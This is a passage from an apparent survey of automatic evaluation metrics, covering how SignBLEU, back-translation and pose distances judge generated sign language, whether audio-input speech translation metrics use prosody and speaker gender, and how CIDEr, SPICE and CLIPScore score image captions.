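Kim and colleagues compared SignBLEU with human judgments of Korean Sign Language, using videos of emergency alerts and weather forecasts. In the first test, four native signers were given 147 sets of five videos and ranked four videos in each set by their similarity to the fifth. In 115 of the sets, the content of the videos differed clearly. Plain BLEU on the hand glosses agreed best with the signers on these sets, and the signers said afterwards that they could have ranked almost all of these videos without non-manual or simultaneous signals. In the other 32 sets, the videos shared more than 90% of their glosses, and versions of SignBLEU that covered all channels did better.

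For the second test, a language model translated 53 Korean sentences into multi-channel labels. Two experienced signers performed the labels exactly as written, mistakes included, so that an awkward avatar would not affect the ratings. They had to practise every sentence and film most more than once. Eighteen evaluators then rated how natural each performance was and how faithfully it matched a reference video. SignBLEU correlated best with both ratings, but the versions that did so covered only the hands. Those versions benefited from counting what the two hands did at the same time.

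Kim and colleagues also ran an automatic check on German, Korean and American collections. They drew two random sets of 100 sentences, treated one as a translation of the other, and scored the written sentences with BLEU and the sign labels with SignBLEU. Over 10,000 repetitions, the best versions of SignBLEU reached rank correlations with the text scores of 0.42, 0.33 and 0.70, compared with 0.28, 0.31 and 0.61 for the best ordinary metrics. In all three collections, the best version of SignBLEU ignored the face and counted no simultaneous pairs. This may be due more to the test than to signing, since BLEU can't reward a facial signal that the written sentences don't reflect.

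The evidence for including the face therefore comes mainly from the 32 difficult rankings. Kim and colleagues also compared up to 24 versions of SignBLEU, so part of the best version's lead may be due to chance. They suggest that the formal material made non-manual signals less important than they would be in spontaneous signing.

This is hard to find out because annotations are scarce. The largest of the three collections has 61,912 training examples but labels only for the hands and mouth. The American collection has the most layers of annotation but only 1,124 training examples. Automatic labelling could help, and Tarigopula has built detectors that use measurements of individual facial movements to identify non-manual signals.

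### Translating generated signing back into text

Systems that turn text into signing often produce a moving skeleton or a video, with no labels for SignBLEU to compare. Evaluators have four main alternatives:

| Method | Channels that can affect the score | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | Any that the translating model uses | The original sentence and a sign-to-text model |
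| Similarity of video and text | Any that the video model uses | The original sentence and a model trained on similar signing |
| Distance between poses | The body points that the evaluator selects | A recording of a person signing the same sentence |
| Several specialised tools | Hands, non-manual signals, space and motion | The original sentence and tools for that sign language |

In back-translation, a second model translates the generated signing into written language, and a text metric compares the result with the original sentence. *Progressive Transformers for End-to-End Sign Language Production* (2020) proposed this as a measure of how understandable the signing is. The method remains common. *A Diffusion-Based Kinematics and Dynamics Model for 3D Sign Language Production* (2026) reports four text metrics on back-translated output, along with two distances between skeletons.

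Two pieces of signing with the same back-translation get the same score, even if the signers' faces move differently. *SiLVERScore* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a system should sign "Mary gave John a book" but swaps the two people, so the direction of the verb shows John giving the book to Mary. If the back-translation model still guesses the expected sentence, the BLEU score is perfect. Such guesses are plausible, since some translation models in Ranum and colleagues' tests kept most of their BLEU score on weather forecasts when the signer's hands were covered.

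The translating model can also fail on good signing. *Direct Translation between Sign Languages* (2026) back-translated recordings of people and got BLEU-4 scores of only 12.1 for American, 15.6 for Chinese and 16.6 for German Sign Language. In *Continuous 3D Multi-Channel Sign Language Production via Progressive Transformers* (2021), generated skeletons scored higher than skeletons extracted from human signing. The paper attributes this to the generated movement being smoother. Smoother input may be easier for the model to translate, but a higher score doesn't mean the system signs better than the interpreter.

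In *Meaningful Pose-Based Sign Language Evaluation*, Jiang, Leong and colleagues (2025) tried a variant that avoids some of these errors. They calculated the probability the model assigns to the original sentence, given the signing, instead of generating a translation. This likelihood can show that a correct sentence was a close second choice, whereas BLEU scores only the one translation the model produces. The likelihood still can't reflect a facial signal that the model doesn't use.

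### Comparing a video directly with its sentence

SiLVERScore skips the written back-translation. It uses CiCo, a model that learned to place videos of signing close to their matching sentences in a shared embedding space. CiCo turns M short clips from the video into vectors Sᵢ and the words of the sentence into vectors Wⱼ. The score is a weighted average of their similarities:

z = (1/M) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (Sᵢ · Wⱼ)

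The weights aᵢⱼ are larger for clips and words that match well. An evaluator needs no reference video and no labels for the face.

Imai and colleagues first checked whether the score separates correct pairs of video and sentence from random ones. On Phoenix-2014T, a correct pair outscored a random one 99% of the time, compared with 72% for BLEU-4 on back-translations and 97% for BERTScore. But a random forecast usually differs from the correct one in many signs, so a model could pass this test without using the face.

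The next experiment concerned prosody in signing, which includes facial expressions, pauses and intensity. Annotators had rated each token of the Phoenix-2014T sentences 0 for no intensity, 1 for low or 2 for high. Imai and colleagues added up these ratings and sorted the sentences into three levels:

| Level | Sum of ratings | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 328 |
| Low | 1 to 4 | 238 |
| High | 5 or more | 76 |

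SiLVERScore was almost uncorrelated with intensity (−0.004). The back-translation scores fell as intensity rose (−0.200 for BLEU-4 and −0.101 for BLEURT). Imai and colleagues call SiLVERScore robust to prosody.

A metric that ignored the face could give the same result. All the sentences in this test came with their correct videos, so a good metric's score should not drop when the signing becomes more intense. But it should drop when the intensity is wrong, for instance when the text forecasts heavy rain and the signer's face shows light rain. The experiment contained no such mismatches, and Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't show that SiLVERScore models prosody. The drop in BLEU is also hard to interpret, because longer sentences can collect a higher sum of ratings and may also be harder to translate.

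Imai and colleagues did not compare SiLVERScore with human ratings, and they expect it to work only on material like its training data. They showed this limitation with another embedding model, SignCLIP, on a collection of American Sign Language videos. Given a word, SignCLIP placed a correct video among its first ten choices only 1.1% of the time before further training on that collection, and 43.9% afterwards.

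### Measuring the distance between poses

Pose metrics compare generated movement with a recording of a person signing the same sentence. Software marks K points on the body in every frame, such as the wrists and fingertips. The distance between a frame x and a frame y is the average distance between corresponding points:

d(x, y) = (1/K) Σ ‖xₖ − yₖ‖

Two people rarely sign at the same speed. Dynamic time warping deals with this by pairing the frames of the two sequences, in order, so that the total distance between paired frames is as small as possible.

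The result depends heavily on which points the evaluator selects. Jiang and colleagues tested 48 versions on isolated American signs, checking whether recordings of the same sign were closer to each other than to recordings of other signs. Among the versions with time warping, the best one using only the hands reached an average precision of 55%, while the best one using the whole upper body reached 43%.

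Adding the face to a metric may not help. Suppose a skeleton has 42 points on the hands and 10 on the eyebrows. If the eyebrows are 1 centimetre too low and everything else is perfect, the average error is only 10/52, or 0.19 centimetres, even though this may turn a question into a statement. If both hands are 5 centimetres too far left but the signs are still clear, the average error is 210/52, or 4.04 centimetres. The harmless difference produces 21 times as much error as the one that may change the meaning. A different but correct way of signing the sentence can produce even more.

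Jiang and colleagues then tested the metrics on whole sentences in the sign languages of German-, French- and Italian-speaking Switzerland. Thirteen native deaf signers rated human recordings and the output of three systems, giving 11,471 ratings. The table shows rank correlations between several metrics and the average human ratings, and its last row shows the agreement among the evaluators.

| Metric | All systems | sign.mt | sign.mt v2 | Sockeye |
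|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned pose distance, hands only | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Earlier pose distance with time warping | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Back-translation, BLEU-4 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| Back-translation, likelihood | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Agreement among evaluators | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

The tuned distance comes close to human agreement overall but does poorly within each system. Much of its 0.76 probably comes from separating Sockeye's poor output from the rest. The evaluators gave Sockeye an average of 5 points out of 100, compared with 22 and 30 for the other two systems, and its average pose distance was more than twice as large as theirs. The likelihood is better for finding which of a system's sentences need work.

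The hands-only metric gives an expressive face and a blank one the same score. Jiang and colleagues say that a more careful selection of points, including non-manual ones, might still be desirable. But the ratings don't measure what this would add, because the evaluators gave each sentence a general rating and the systems differed in much more than their faces.

Other researchers have used this study to justify different pose metrics. *Direct Translation between Sign Languages* cites it as a reason to prefer pose error to BLEU, but measures the error with a different alignment procedure and includes points on the whole body. Jiang and colleagues' results ranged from −0.41 to 0.76 depending on the implementation, so a good result for one pose metric is weak evidence that another works well.

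Pose metrics and text metrics can rank the same systems differently. In *SignRR* (2026), Sign-IDD had the lowest pose error on Phoenix-2014T, but SignRR beat it on every back-translation score. The *SignRR* paper interprets this as SignRR having a better balance between accurate poses and intelligibility. Without ratings by signers, the result could also mean that SignRR's movements suit the back-translation model.

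### Checking grammar, form and movement separately

Cory, Ivashechkin and colleagues (2026) combine several kinds of evidence in *BackTranslation2.0*, a metric for generated signing. One group of tools identifies the signs, their form and their positions in space, and measures the smoothness of the movement and the quality of the image. Language models then compare this evidence with what the original sentence requires. There are separate comparisons for the choice of signs, the hands, the non-manual signals and the direction of movement. Fixed formulas turn the results into four scores:

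- **Grammatical correctness** covers the use of space, pointing and the direction of verbs.
- **Phonological accuracy** covers the form of the signs: handshape, location, movement, orientation and non-manual features.
- **Motion fluency** covers how natural and smooth the movement is.
- **Generation fidelity** covers image quality and whether the body looks anatomically plausible.

Unlike ordinary back-translation, this method specifically checks for the mistake of swapping John and Mary. It also records the evidence behind each score, so a developer can see whether a low score came from a wrong sign or a jerky movement.

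Cory and colleagues tested the metric on British Sign Language output that native deaf signers had rated on the same four qualities. They developed the rating procedure with linguists and deaf experts, and compared the metric with six others. The metric's scores correlated strongly with the ratings on all four qualities. This evidence is more direct than that for SignBLEU or SiLVERScore, but it covers only one sign language, and the metric would need suitable tools for each new one.

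The correlations also don't show how well the metric scores the face. Phonological accuracy combines non-manual features with four properties of the hands, so it could follow the human ratings closely even if the facial part worked badly. The language models must also infer the right expression from a written sentence. In some sign languages, a question mark is enough to show that the eyebrows should rise, but the word "rain" doesn't show how heavy the rain should look. Evaluators could test the facial part by freezing the eyebrows in a well-rated animation and leaving the hands unchanged. If this turns a question into a statement and the score doesn't fall, the metric doesn't detect the change in meaning.

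## Speech translation metrics that receive the voice and do not use it

Researchers have tested speech translation metrics by keeping the words of a sentence the same and changing the voice. Scores from metrics that receive the recording hardly change, even when those metrics agree fairly well with human ratings of ordinary translations.

### When the voice decides the translation

English often leaves open something that another language has to express. The table shows two examples from Tsiamas, Sperber and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Is More than Words*, and one from Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues (2020), in *Gender in Danger?*

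| English sentence | What the listener hears | Meaning | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| These are German teachers. | Stress on "German" | They teach German | Dies sind Deutschlehrer. |
| | Stress on "teachers" | They come from Germany | Dies sind deutsche Lehrer. |
| John laughed at the party. | Pause after "laughed" | He laughed while he was there | John lachte während der Party. |
| | Pause after "at" | He made fun of the party | John lachte über die Party. |
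| I was born and brought up in Mumbai. | A woman's voice | The speaker is a woman | Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai. |
| | A man's voice | The speaker is a man | Sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai. |

In the last example, the Italian words for "born" and "brought up" must agree with the speaker's gender, which the English words don't reveal. A voice is only a clue to gender. Bentivogli and colleagues acknowledge that gender isn't necessarily binary, but they use two categories because speech translation data are scarce.

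The speaker's emotion can also affect the translation. "The surgery went as expected" can be good or bad news depending on whether the speaker sounds happy or sad, and a translator may choose different words for each. But sometimes the most natural translation is as ambiguous as the original, so the same words work for both.

### ContraProST and the 50% limit

Tsiamas and colleagues built ContraProST to test translation from English speech into German, Spanish and Japanese. They automated almost every step:

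1. GPT-4 wrote about 5,500 English sentences, each with two ways of saying it and an explanation of what each would mean. The differences involve stress, pauses, intonation, emotion or politeness.
2. A speech synthesiser from OpenAI produced both versions in six voices. The researchers discarded recordings that a speech recogniser did not transcribe perfectly, and chose among the rest with automatic tests of features such as loudness, pitch and pauses. About 2,800 sentences survived.
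3. GPT-4 translated both versions, using a written description of the prosody and the meaning.
4. GPT-4 then picked the most suitable translation for each version separately. The researchers removed sentences for which it picked the same translation twice, which left between 1,294 and 1,386 per language.

Each example therefore has one English text, two recordings and two translations, and each translation is correct for one recording and wrong for the other.

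A transcript-based metric has the same problem here as with the two hotel guests. It prefers the same translation for both recordings, so it is right about exactly one of them, or about neither if the translations tie. If they tie in a share t of the examples, the pairwise accuracy is

PA = (1 − t) / 2

Without ties, this is exactly 50%, however good the metric is at judging translations in general.

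The result depends on the two transcripts being identical. A speech recogniser might add a question mark to "You can solve this problem" when the speaker's voice rises, and a transcript-based metric could then tell the question from the statement. Tsiamas and colleagues found that intonation was the only category that translation systems handled consistently, and that even systems working from automatic transcripts could handle it because of the punctuation.

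ContraProST was designed to test speech translation systems, not metrics. It uses the text metric xCOMET to check whether a system's output for each recording in a pair is closer to the matching translation than to the other one. A system that ignores the voice produces the same output for both recordings. That output can't be closer to each translation than to the other, so the system scores 0%.

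Of the seven systems in the main comparison, SALMONN, a language model with audio input, most often got both recordings right, in 14.8% of examples, but it had the lowest score for ordinary translation quality. A combination of the speech recogniser Whisper and the translation model NLLB had the highest ordinary score but got both right in only 5.2%. An evaluator can therefore use a text metric to detect a system that ignores prosody, if the references reflect the prosody and the evaluator compares the two recordings.

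ContraProST can't show how often prosody matters in real speech. Its synthetic voices also don't always express the intended prosody clearly, which Tsiamas and colleagues consider the most important flaw in the data. They leave checks by human annotators to future work, so it is unclear how close to 100% a careful listener would score.

### MuST-SHE and the speaker's gender

Bentivogli and colleagues took their material from recordings and translations of TED talks. They selected sentences in which at least one gender-neutral English word becomes masculine or feminine in Italian or French, and later added Spanish. For each correct translation, two linguists independently wrote a wrong version that differed only in the gender of these words. They disagreed in about 11% of cases, all because of oversights that they could correct.

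In about half of the sentences, the speakers talk about themselves and only the voice reveals their gender. In the others, words such as "she" or "mom" reveal the gender of the person being discussed. Masculine and feminine cases are nearly equal in number.

ContraProST has two recordings of each sentence, but MuST-SHE has only one, with no speaker of another gender saying the same words. The derivation above therefore doesn't apply to MuST-SHE, and a transcript-based metric can score above or below 50% on it even without ties.

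### Nine ways of judging a translation

Züfle and colleagues tested metrics on 15,972 pairs of translations from ContraProST and 1,612 from MuST-SHE. They also compared the metrics with human ratings of about 5,560 segments that four systems translated from conference talks.

Two of the metrics with audio input already existed. BLASER 2.0 compares a vector for the recording with a vector for the translation. In *SpeechQE*, Han, Duh and Carpuat (2024) connected Whisper's audio encoder to a language model specialised in translation and trained the combined model to predict quality scores.

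Züfle and colleagues added SpeechCOMET, which works like COMETKiwi but computes the source vector from audio. One version uses Whisper's encoder and another uses SONAR, an encoder that represents the meaning of whole sentences in many languages. They trained SpeechCOMET on 33,721 human-rated translations with 229 hours of speech, and some versions also on another 490,943 with synthetic speech. They also used Qwen2.5-Omni, a 7-billion-parameter language model that accepts audio, as an automatic judge, both as released and after further training on the human ratings.

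The table gives their main results as percentages. The ranges cover the three target languages of each contrast set.

| Metric | Source input | Agreement on segments (τ_b) | Agreement on systems | MuST-SHE | ContraProST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi | text | 34.6 | 87.7 | 55.2–61.5 | 50.0 |
| SpeechQE | audio | 29.8 | 75.2 | 31.0–37.0 | 20.0–38.2 |
| BLASER 2.0 | audio | 24.4 | 76.5 | 51.6–52.0 | 51.0–51.5 |
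| SpeechCOMET, SONAR | audio | 20.1 | 61.0 | 50.9–53.1 | 50.0 |
| SpeechCOMET, Whisper | audio | 17.8 | 56.7 | 50.7–52.8 | 50.0–50.1 |
| SpeechCOMET, large | text and audio | 34.4 | 76.5 | 51.1–58.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | text | 47.1 | 88.5 | 13.8–15.4 | 14.0–26.1 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | audio | 40.1 | 70.1 | 15.0–35.9 | 15.7–21.9 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | text and audio | 49.9 | 80.6 | 6.3–8.2 | 8.8–20.4 |

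The fine-tuned Qwen model with text and audio agreed best with the human ratings of segments, scoring 49.9 compared with COMETKiwi's 34.6. Training on the ratings contributed much more to this lead than audio did. The same model scored 47.1 from text alone, and the text-only version was better at ranking whole systems.

The size of the lead is also uncertain. Züfle and colleagues found no significant difference between COMETKiwi and the best model, although the confidence intervals for their scores don't overlap. Ties may partly explain the discrepancy. τ_b is undefined when a judge gives all the translations of a segment the same score, so the average for a judge with many ties depends on whether such segments count.

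Telling the judge what to listen for had no consistent effect. With audio alone, a prompt about the speaker's gender raised the original Qwen model's accuracy on French from 28.3% to 32.3%, but hardly changed it on Italian. A prompt about prosody lowered its accuracy on ContraProST's German examples from 31.6% to 15.3%.

### Accuracy below 50%

Language models tend to use only a few different scores, so two similar translations often tie. Before fine-tuning, the text-only Qwen judge scored 23.8% on ContraProST's German examples, which means about 52% were ties, according to the formula for PA. After fine-tuning, it scored 14.0%, which means about 72% were ties. Züfle and colleagues confirm that its accuracy is exactly 50% when ties are excluded.

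The formula no longer applies to a judge that receives the recordings, so that judge's accuracy is harder to interpret. If it gets 32% of the comparisons right and 36% were ties, it was right in half of the rest, which is no better than chance. If 60% were ties, it was right in 80% of the rest and must have used something in the recordings. Züfle and colleagues say that the audio judges follow the same tie-driven pattern as the text-only one and show no sign of detecting gender or prosody. Publishing the share of ties next to each accuracy would make this claim easy to check.

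BLASER and the original Qwen model show faint signs of sensitivity to intonation. BLASER got 56.0% of those comparisons right, significantly more than chance. The original Qwen model scored 41.2% on them with audio and 27.3% with text, though fewer ties could also explain this difference. Neither metric is accurate enough to check whether a translator turned a question into a statement.

### How COMETKiwi beats chance on gender

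Although COMETKiwi never receives the voice, it chose the correct gender in 61.5% of the Spanish pairs, 60.6% of the French and 55.2% of the Italian, significantly more than chance in each case.

A preference for masculine forms can't explain this by itself, because in a balanced test set, a metric with that preference loses as much on women's sentences as it gains on men's. Many quality estimation metrics do prefer masculine forms. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 metrics on sentences that leave a person's gender open, and most of them, including COMETKiwi, gave masculine translations higher scores. *FairQE* (2026) reports the same tendency across most language pairs.

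Let q_m be the share of men's sentences for which a metric prefers the masculine translation, and q_f the share of women's sentences for which it does so. With equal numbers of each and no ties,

PA = (q_m + 1 − q_f) / 2 = 1/2 + (q_m − q_f) / 2

A metric that always prefers the masculine translation scores 50%. COMETKiwi scores 61.5%, so it must prefer the masculine 23 percentage points more often when the speaker is a man than when the speaker is a woman. It receives no audio, so the difference must come from the text.

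The English words may contain clues to gender. In Zaranis and colleagues' tests, COMETKiwi chose the correct form 89% of the time when the sentence revealed someone's gender. If three in ten Spanish pairs contained such a clue and COMETKiwi guessed at random on the rest, it would score about 61.7%. Three in ten would be a high share if all the sentences came from the half of MuST-SHE where the correct form depends on the voice, but weaker hints, such as a stereotypically male occupation, could also help.

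The way the linguists made the pairs may also matter. The correct translation is always the original and the wrong one is always an edited copy, which may read less naturally. One edited Italian translation contains the phrase "questi signore anziani", in which masculine words surround a feminine noun. A metric could reject this for its grammar alone. In that sentence the words reveal the gender, but similar slips elsewhere would have the same effect.

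Both advantages would disappear if a man and a woman each recorded every sentence and evaluators tested both translations with both recordings. COMETKiwi could not exceed 50% on such a test.

### Missing from the vector, or present and unused

Züfle and colleagues offer three explanations for why metrics with audio input fail: encoders discard the relevant sounds, metrics do not use them, and the training data do too little to make metrics use them.

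They used probes to examine the encoders. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a feature, such as the speaker's gender, from the numbers that a larger model computes. If the probe succeeds, the numbers contain information about the feature, though the larger model may not use it.

With SONAR, probes for gender, intonation and emotion did at most slightly better than always choosing the most common label. Züfle and colleagues suspect that training SONAR to give sentences with the same meaning similar vectors across languages also removed differences between voices. SONAR preserved grammatical features such as tense better than Whisper did, which fits this explanation.

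Probes accurately recovered all three features from Whisper and Qwen, but the metrics built on these models failed to detect gender or prosody. The information was therefore available to these metrics but did not usefully affect their scores.

The result for gender is the most convincing. For intonation, Tsiamas and colleagues used Whisper itself to select the recordings, favouring those for which it predicted the intended punctuation mark, so it is unsurprising that a probe could read intonation from Whisper's vectors. Probes of text-only models also did well on intonation and emotion, because the transcripts in this experiment contained question marks, capitals and asterisks that revealed the answer. The metrics themselves probably received the sentences without these cues, since COMETKiwi would be unlikely to score exactly 50.0% otherwise.

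The third explanation has the least direct evidence. Züfle and colleagues argue that the voice rarely changes the correct translation in ordinary training data, so a metric can learn to predict ratings without it. Fine-tuning on the ratings also barely changed the probes' accuracy on grammatical features. But the study did not include the obvious test, which would be to train a metric on many examples in which the voice matters.

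The origin of the ratings supports their argument. Part of SpeechCOMET's training data comes from a 2023 competition in which, according to Han and colleagues, raters saw the source as text. Someone who reads "These are German teachers" can't tell which word was stressed, so they can't penalise a translator for missing the stress.

SpeechQE's training scores came from xCOMET, not from people. Han and colleagues ran seven translation systems on a collection of short recordings and gave xCOMET each output along with a human transcript and a reference translation. If the reference doesn't reflect the speaker's tone, the score doesn't either, so SpeechQE could not learn about tone from that score.

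### Giving the metric the wrong recording

A metric might also give any fluent translation a high score, regardless of the source. To check this, Züfle and colleagues replaced each source with a random one from the same data and measured how much the metric's agreement with human ratings fell.

| Metric | Source input | τ_b with the correct source | Change with a random source |
|---|---|---|---|
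| COMETKiwi | text | 34.6 | −24.9 |
| SpeechQE | audio | 29.8 | −22.5 |
| BLASER 2.0 | audio | 24.4 | −15.4 |
| SpeechCOMET, SONAR | audio | 20.1 | −3.1 |
| SpeechCOMET, Whisper | audio | 17.8 | −2.4 |
| SpeechCOMET, large | text and audio | 34.4 | −30.2 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | audio | 40.1 | −25.5 |

The two audio-only versions of SpeechCOMET lost so little agreement with the raters that the difference was not statistically significant. Most of their agreement comes from the translation alone. The large version that takes both audio and transcripts depends heavily on the source text and very little on the audio. Shuffling only the transcripts lowered its agreement by 30.6 points, while shuffling only the recordings lowered it by 0.3.

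SpeechQE passes the test of swapping in a random recording but still misses prosody. A random recording has different words as well as a different voice, so a metric that only recognises words will detect that the translation no longer matches. To test whether a metric uses prosody, an evaluator has to swap in a recording of the same words with a different delivery, as ContraProST does.

Recognising words directly from sound is useful in itself. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a Spanish speaker mentions a championship ("campeonato"). A speech recogniser transcribed this as "campamento" and the translation system made the same mistake, so both texts referred to a camp. A text metric using this transcript therefore scored the translation 0.93 out of 1. SpeechQE scored it 0.50, much closer to xCOMET's score of 0.61, which was based on the correct transcript and a reference.

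On average, metrics that receive the audio have only a small advantage over text metrics. Han and colleagues compared metrics with human ratings of 4,160 translations of conference talks. SpeechQE, which receives the audio, had a correlation of 0.509 with the ratings, while the best text metric using automatic transcripts reached 0.503. COMETKiwi reached 0.580 with human transcripts, so accurate transcripts helped more than access to the audio.

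### When the translation is also speech

Evaluators usually score systems that translate speech directly into speech by transcribing the output with a speech recogniser and applying BLEU or another text metric to the transcript. The recogniser's mistakes then affect the score, and the method cannot be used for the many languages that lack a good recogniser or, like Hokkien, a standard written form.

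Chen, Duquenne and colleagues (2023), in *BLASER*, introduced a metric that needs no transcripts. It turns three recordings into vectors: the source s, the system's output h and a spoken reference r. The simple version averages two cosine similarities:

BLASER = [cos(s, h) + cos(r, h)] / 2

A second version joins r and h with products and absolute differences of the vectors, much as COMETKiwi does, and a small network learns to predict human ratings from the result. Chen and colleagues tested the metric on seven translation directions. At the sentence level, the trained version correlated with human ratings significantly better than BLEU on transcripts in all seven, and better than COMET on transcripts in five.

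These results make BLASER a good alternative where transcription is unreliable, but they don't show that it measures how a translation sounds. Chen and colleagues asked the raters to score how similar the source and the output were in meaning, from 1 to 5, so an urgent warning delivered in a bored voice could get a 5. The spoken references were synthesized from written translations, so they didn't preserve the original speaker's delivery.

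BLASER's encoders are another reason to doubt that it reflects tone of voice. Its speech encoders are trained to match the vectors of LASER, a model for written sentences. Two recordings of the same sentence therefore have the same target vector, and a perfectly trained encoder would give them identical vectors even if the speakers' tones differed. Evaluators who care about delivery need ratings of delivery and a metric that predicts them.

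### What a transcript can replace

Cettolo and colleagues tested automatic transcripts and back-translations as substitutes for human transcripts, and their results support continuing to use text metrics on speech translation. They scored the same translations with a human transcript and with each substitute, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores.

With Whisper's transcripts, scores from the learned metric MetricX correlated with the originals at an average of 0.97 on TED talks and 0.96 on speeches in the European Parliament. With randomly shuffled transcripts, the correlations fell to 0.58 and 0.51. COMET was a less informative test because its scores still correlated with the originals at 0.98 after shuffling, which suggests that it relies mostly on the reference.

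When the word error rate was 20% or lower, automatic transcripts were better than back-translations in 87.4% of the comparisons. Above 20%, back-translations were better in 85.5%. The type of translation system did not affect this choice, and the language pair almost never did. A comparison with human quality ratings also supported the method.

The main experiments, however, used the same metric with a human transcript as the standard. Since that transcript leaves out the voice, a perfect replacement would leave it out too. The results therefore support using automatic transcripts to compare how well systems translate the words, but not how well they handle gender agreement or prosody.

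Even for words, automatic transcripts replace human ones better when comparing whole systems than when scoring individual segments. In Züfle and colleagues' tests, Whisper's transcripts had a word error rate of 24.4%. Using them instead of human transcripts lowered COMETKiwi's agreement with the raters on segments from 34.6 to 28.6, but its agreement on systems only from 87.7 to 87.0. A developer can usually identify the best of several systems without human transcripts, but finding the bad translations in a particular talk is harder without them.

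The recogniser should also be independent of the systems under test. Many systems transcribe the speech and then translate the transcript. If an evaluator uses the same transcript as the source text, a misheard word matches its faithful translation, as with the Spanish camp, and this can inflate the score. Cettolo and colleagues found signs of this inflation and excluded these cases from their later totals.

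Back-translation can preserve a distinction that a transcript loses. "Deutschlehrer" might come back into English as "teachers of German", which shows the reading the translator had in mind. The Italian "nata" would come back only as "born", so the speaker's gender would still be lost. The method can preserve the effect of stress only if the person who wrote the reference heard the recording.

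## Scoring captions against the picture instead of another caption

The evaluation of image captions has changed in much the same way as that of speech translation. The first standard metrics compared a system's caption only with captions people had written. Later metrics also use the picture, but the best known of them often fails to capture who is doing what to whom.

### Agreement with other people's captions

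Engineers first scored captions with BLEU, which rewards any run of words that also occurs in a reference. Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) illustrate the problem in *SPICE* with two captions that share five words in a row but describe very different pictures, "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field".

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, had already reduced the weight of such stock phrases. Their metric measures how closely a caption c matches the consensus of m reference captions, s₁ to s_m. Each n-gram k in a caption gets the weight

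g_k = (k's share of the caption's n-grams) × log(number of images / number of images with k in a reference)

CIDEr then compares these weights with those of each reference:

CIDErₙ = (1/m) Σⱼ cos(g(c), g(sⱼ))

The cosine is 1 if two captions have the same n-grams in the same proportions, and 0 if they share no n-grams with nonzero weight. The final score averages the results for n-grams of one to four words.

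SPICE looks past the wording. A parser breaks each caption into simple facts about objects, their attributes and their relations. Precision P is the share of the caption's facts that also occur in the references, recall R is the share of the references' facts that occur in the caption, and

SPICE = 2PR / (P + R)

All three metrics can favour a caption that is wrong about the picture. Suppose a photograph shows a woman standing with a red umbrella in her hand and a dog asleep nearby, and the reference caption is "A woman holds a red umbrella". For CIDEr, assume that "a" occurs in the references for every image, so it has no weight, and that "umbrella" has twice the weight of each of the other words.

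| Caption | BLEU-4 | CIDEr (single words) | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman holds a blue umbrella (wrong) | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| A woman stands near a sleeping dog (correct) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The wrong caption contains three of the reference's four facts, all but the colour, while the correct caption shares only the woman with the reference. More references would do little to raise the correct caption's score unless one of them mentioned the dog.

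Anderson and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data, using human ratings of captions written by people and by 15 systems from a 2015 captioning competition. They correlated each metric's scores with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as a human's. The correlation was 0.05 for BLEU-4, 0.43 for CIDEr and 0.88 for SPICE. BLEU-4 also had a correlation of −0.63 with ratings of detail, so systems that wrote more detailed captions tended to get lower BLEU-4 scores.

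Vedantam and colleagues designed CIDEr to measure how typical a description is, and they observe that the most typical description is often not the one people like best. The dog caption's low score therefore isn't necessarily a fault in CIDEr, but it becomes one when someone reads the score as a measure of accuracy.

The human judgments used to validate CIDEr didn't involve the picture either. Workers read three sentences and chose which of two was more similar to the third. Similar checks are still used. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) reports that an automatic judge's grades correlated with those of two graduate students at 0.82 for descriptions of sound and 0.73 for descriptions of video. The students compared the descriptions with reference captions and never saw the videos, so an error in a reference would distort both their grades and the judge's.

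### CLIPScore and what it misses

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, did without references. Their metric uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. CLIP turns an image into a vector v and a caption into a vector c, and its training makes these vectors similar for matching pairs and dissimilar for others. The score is

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

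The cosines usually lie between 0 and about 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 stretches the scale to roughly 0 to 1. A caption can now get credit for mentioning the sleeping dog even if no human-written reference mentions it.

CLIPScore correlated better with human ratings than the older metrics did. On Flickr8K-Expert, a set of 17,000 expert ratings, its rank correlation (Kendall's τ_c, multiplied by 100) was 51.2, compared with 44.9 for SPICE, 43.9 for CIDEr and 30.8 for BLEU-4. Hessel and colleagues also paired correct captions with versions that had one wrong noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore scored the correct caption higher in 87.2% of cases. CIDEr did so in 82.5% with one reference and 90.6% with four, so several good references can make up for not having the picture when the error is this simple.

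CLIP is best at recognising the right objects. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested it on choosing between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP was right 56% of the time for spatial relations and 61% for verbs, where guessing would give 50%. It reached 62% when the wrong caption swapped two objects' attributes, as in "the open cat and the crouched door".

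CLIP's training explains much of this. CLIP learned to pick out an image's caption from many others, few of which mention both a horse and grass. A model can therefore pick the right caption without learning which one eats the other. Yuksekgonul and colleagues support this explanation by showing that shuffling the words in captions barely reduced most models' ability to match them with images.

Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023), in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, tested CLIPScore itself. They turned questions and answers about photographs into 38,383 pairs of captions that had most of their words in common, one with the right answer and one with a wrong one. CLIPScore failed to rank the correct caption higher in 46% of pairs, while people chose wrongly in 15.4% of a sample. Other experiments looked at particular weaknesses:

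- **Counts.** Captions with a wrong number scored slightly higher on average than captions with the right one (0.475 and 0.468).
- **Negation.** In 41% of cases, a false caption made by negating the correct one scored higher.
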